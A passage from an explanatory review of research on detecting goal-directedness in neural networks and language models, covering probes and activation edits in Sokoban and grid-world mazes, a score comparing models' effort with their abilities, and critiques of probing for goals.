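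Bush and colleagues looked for plans with probes, which are small classifiers trained to read a feature off a network's activations. For each square, one kind of probe predicted whether the character would step there later and from which direction. Another predicted whether the character would push a box off the square and in which direction. The smallest probes received only the 32 numbers a layer stored for that square. These probes did far better than similar probes trained on the board itself, which suggests that the network had already computed the answers and the probes only read them.

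On a map of the board, the predictions formed connected routes from boxes to targets. The routes grew forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, and the network sometimes replaced a route that turned out to be blocked. When Bush and colleagues made the character stand still for five steps, the predictions became more accurate as the network kept computing.

They then built levels with a short route, which the network normally took, and a long one. They tried to change its plan by altering the activations to represent "never" on squares along the short route, and to represent the direction that led into the long one. They counted an attempt as successful only if the network then solved the level by the long route. For comparison, they also changed the activations by the same amount in random directions.

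| Layer changed | Character's route: plan | Character's route: random | Box's route: plan | Box's route: random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The effects of the random changes on the character's route varied widely, with standard deviations of more than 30 percentage points across five attempts. Even so, changing the plan worked better than the random changes in every layer, which is strong evidence that the network acts on the plan that the probes read. The same experiment could not be done on a lookup table, because it has no internal plan to change.

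Richens and colleagues warn that using this kind of test as evidence for a world model can be circular, because a system that responds sensibly to such changes must already have a causal model. The reasoning is circular if researchers assume that the system will respond sensibly. Bush and colleagues instead measured whether it did, and it could have failed.

The experiment is less informative about the network's goal. In the successful runs, the network took a worse route but still got every box onto a target, which is what we would expect if the researchers had changed its plan but not the goal the plan served. But they didn't look for a representation of that goal, and something else could easily be mistaken for one. For example, a change that made the network treat an ordinary square as a target would alter its map, not its goal. A change to the goal would leave the map intact and make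 the network plan for a different outcome, such as pushing boxes off targets.

### GPT-OSS-20B in grid worlds

In a study presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, Arghal and colleagues used both behavioural tests and probes to examine the language model GPT-OSS-20B. The model received a grid as text, with instructions to reach a goal square in as few steps as possible, and chose one move at a time. The grids were 7, 9, 11, 13 or 15 squares across, and wall density ranged from 0 (open) to 1 (a maze with no loops) in steps of 0.2. The researchers generated ten grids for each combination of size and density and ran the model ten times on each grid.

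On average, 97.3% of the model's moves were optimal in the smallest grids and 78.7% in the largest. In open grids every move was optimal, but in mazes only 66.6% were. Rotating, reflecting or transposing a grid, or swapping the start and the goal, made no significant difference. This is some evidence that the model responds to the task and not to a particular layout. But if the original grids had goals on every side, the test could miss a habit such as moving right, because gains in accuracy on some reflected grids would cancel losses on others.

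Other grids contained a key. When the key opened a door that blocked the way, the model fetched it and reached the goal in all 100 runs. When the researchers removed the door, the model still picked up the useless key in 17% of runs. A third set had two equally short routes, one with a useless key on it. The model picked up the key in 67.3% of runs. It reached the goal in 71.4% of runs with the key present and 75.5% without it, a difference that could easily be chance.

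Arghal and colleagues suggest that the model had learned during training to associate keys with progress in games. The instructions may also have contributed, since they explained keys and doors even when there was no door.

To find out what the model's activations encoded about each grid, the researchers recorded them just before and just after the model wrote out its reasoning. They trained probes to predict what was on a square from these activations and the square's coordinates. Before the reasoning, a probe with a hidden layer was right about 70% of the time, and 75.7% of the time on 11-by-11 grids. A simpler linear probe was right 39.1% of the time on grids of that size. The decoded maps usually marked the true positions of the model's character and the goal, but also marked neighbouring squares. The best single guess for either position was less than two steps off on average, even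 in the largest grids. After the reasoning, overall accuracy fell from 75% to 60%.

The researchers then compared the model's moves with these maps. On average, 82.5% of its moves were optimal on the decoded map, as were 57.9% of the moves that were mistakes on the real grid. They infer that many failures came from an inaccurate picture of the grid rather than a lack of goal-directedness. But about 87% of the model's moves were optimal on the real grid, so the real grid explained its behaviour better than the decoded map. The probe had probably recovered a degraded copy of whatever the model was using. Allowing several possible positions for the character and the goal made the decoded maps fit better than the real grid, but more candidates also give any move more chances to count as optimal.

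The researchers used another probe to read the model's next ten moves all at once. It got the next move right 66.5% of the time after the reasoning and 41.5% before it, compared with 25% for random guessing. Before the reasoning, it got all of the next five moves right 7.3% of the time, compared with 0.1% for guessing. The researchers also varied the probe's size to check that it wasn't solving the maze itself. Larger probes didn't consistently do better, which suggests it wasn't. Random guessing is a weak baseline, though, and a probe given only the grid, like the one Bush and colleagues used, would have been a more demanding one.

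Attempts to change the model's behaviour by editing its activations gave a less clear result than in Sokoban. The experiment replaced activations with those from a run in which the character or the goal was somewhere else. Replacing them in a single layer didn't change the model's move in any of 456 attempts. Replacing them in every layer at once did change it, but only at the text of the grid or just before the answer. In 144 control cases where the replacement should have made no difference, the move stayed the same. But replacing every layer's activations for the grid is close to showing the model a different grid, so this result doesn't show that the model acts on the map the probe decoded.

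The decoded map includes the goal square, but that doesn't show that the model has the goal of reaching it. A model instructed to avoid the square, or just to describe the grid, might encode the square's position equally well. One way to look for the goal itself would be to keep the grid the same, vary the instruction, and search for activations that change with the model's goal.

### Ability and effort

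The score in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* allows for a model's abilities without looking inside it. Everitt and colleagues define it as

$$\frac{\text{actual performance}-\text{random performance}}{\text{performance with full use of abilities}-\text{random performance}}.$$

Suppose a model has to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. Random pairs average 15 cm, the model's towers average 17 cm, and they would average 18 cm if it fully used its measuring skill. The model scores 2/3 because it achieved 2 cm of the possible 3 cm improvement over random pairs.

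To estimate what a model could have achieved, the researchers test the necessary skills one at a time. In the tower task, the model can measure each block as often as it likes, but each measurement has random error. They first ask the model only to estimate a block's height, and record its errors. They then simulate a builder that makes errors of the same size but always stacks the two blocks that seem tallest. Other tasks require the model to divide blocks into two towers of nearly equal height, sometimes with random actions and irrelevant Wikipedia text added.

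The tests covered eight models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind in spring 2025, all since superseded. Most fell short of full goal-directedness on some tasks. Every model took fewer measurements when measuring was only one step in a larger task. Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote that it should probably measure again, then carried on without doing so. Encouraging one model to "really go for it" helped somewhat, but it still performed well below its ability.

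The models ranked in roughly the same order on all the tasks, which suggests that the score reflects a fairly stable trait. But the score measures only how strongly a model pursues the goal in the prompt. As Everitt and colleagues point out, developers may also have trained these models to keep their answers short or finish quickly, and a model with either aim might skip measurements. A low score could therefore mean that the model only weakly pursues the goal of building the tower, or that it is strongly pursuing another goal.

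### Probing for goal-directedness itself

Some researchers have tried to detect goal-directedness directly from activations. In *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, Xu and Rivera (2024) propose that a goal-directed policy looks like the result of optimising for a reward. They pick two ways of generating policies, such as optimising for a random reward and choosing actions at random, and score a policy by how much more likely the first is to produce it than the second. They also compare sparse rewards, which only a few states provide, with rewards spread over many states. They expect policies for sparse rewards to be more far-sighted, because an agent may have to take many unrewarded steps before reaching a reward.

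To apply this to a language model, the researchers fine-tuned copies of Llama-2-7B on maths problems. The training signal came from every token (a word or piece of a word) in a text for some copies, and from one random token for others. A classifier learned to tell the two kinds apart by their activations, and it also correctly ranked models fine-tuned on a different set of maths problems. But a training signal from one token isn't a distant goal, so the classifier may have detected only how the researchers trained the models, not what the models pursue.

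A test in a simple taxi game supports this doubt. Xu and Rivera changed 70 to 80 actions in each trained policy so that the taxi got stuck in loops. The altered policies should have been rated less goal-directed, but the classifiers for this game rated them about the same. Xu and Rivera report this as evidence against their method and acknowledge that nobody has a reliable set of goal-directed and non-goal-directed systems to check such classifiers against.

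Rajcic and Søgaard argue that different systems, or different parts of one system, can pursue the same goal by entirely different internal means, so there may be no common pattern for a probe to find. They add that a goal may also depend on facts outside the system. For example, a mouse that has learned to search for something yellow may be searching for cheese, though nothing inside it represents cheese as such.

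To support the first objection, they trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two classification tasks. They then trained probes to identify a network's task from its weights, but the probes did no better than chance.

This result is less damaging than it seems. The probes read raw weights, which can differ between two networks that behave identically because the same units can be stored in a different order. Xu and Rivera, Bush and colleagues, and Arghal and colleagues all read activations instead. Sorting points into two classes is also a poor stand-in for pursuing a goal. The experiment does give a reason not to expect a probe trained on one network to work on another, but the Sokoban probes did not have to transfer between networks.

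Rajcic and Søgaard also cite work on mice whose brain cells tracked progress through a task without needing an explicit representation of the goal. If networks work similarly, a probe for the goal could fail where a probe for progress succeeds. Arghal and colleagues trained a progress probe, which estimated the model's distance from the goal square with an average error of about 2.7 steps. But a model could track this distance without aiming to reduce it.

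### Applying MEG and free energy to hidden states

MacDermott and colleagues hope to combine behavioural and internal evidence by letting MEG's utility functions take a network's hidden states as input. Currently, an observer who suspects that the *CoinRun* network has a goal must guess which features of the game the goal involves, such as the coin or the right-hand wall. With hidden states, the observer could use the features the network has learned. The algorithm would then fit a utility function to those states and score it as usual.

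MEG could then give the planner and the table different scores, since their hidden states differ. But the table could easily score higher. The row in use records the table's whole history, so a utility function over rows can reward exactly the path the table takes, which gives the table the maximum score. Hidden states near a network's output cause a similar problem. They may only record which button the network is about to press, so a utility function over them can again list the network's own actions.

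An observer could reduce the problem by using only activations that probes had linked to the outside world, such as those that track the coin's position, and by penalising complicated utility functions. The best check would be to change the activations directly. If the fitted function assigned high utility to activations that represent the coin on the left, an engineer could produce those activations while the coin was on the right and see whether the network went left. Even then, a change of direction might show only that the network represented the coin as being in a different place and was following the same rule for acting on that representation.

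A free-energy analysis of an ordinary trained network would need much of the same evidence. Friston and colleagues wrote the generative model for their *Pong* simulations, so they knew where to find the agent's beliefs. In a trained network, an investigator would have to decode the beliefs before testing whether the network's predictions guide its choices, as the "sentient" grade requires.

The Sokoban experiments come close to this, but the whole board is visible, so the network never has to choose between gaining information and making progress. Grids with hidden squares would be a better test. Arghal and colleagues tried grids in which squares stayed hidden until the character came near, but GPT-OSS-20B ran into walls and returned to dead ends it had already seen. The stronger GPT-5.1-Thinking also retraced its steps and returned to known dead ends. In such grids, an investigator would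 first have to work out whether a model fails to explore because it assigns no value to the information or because it can't keep track of where it has been.
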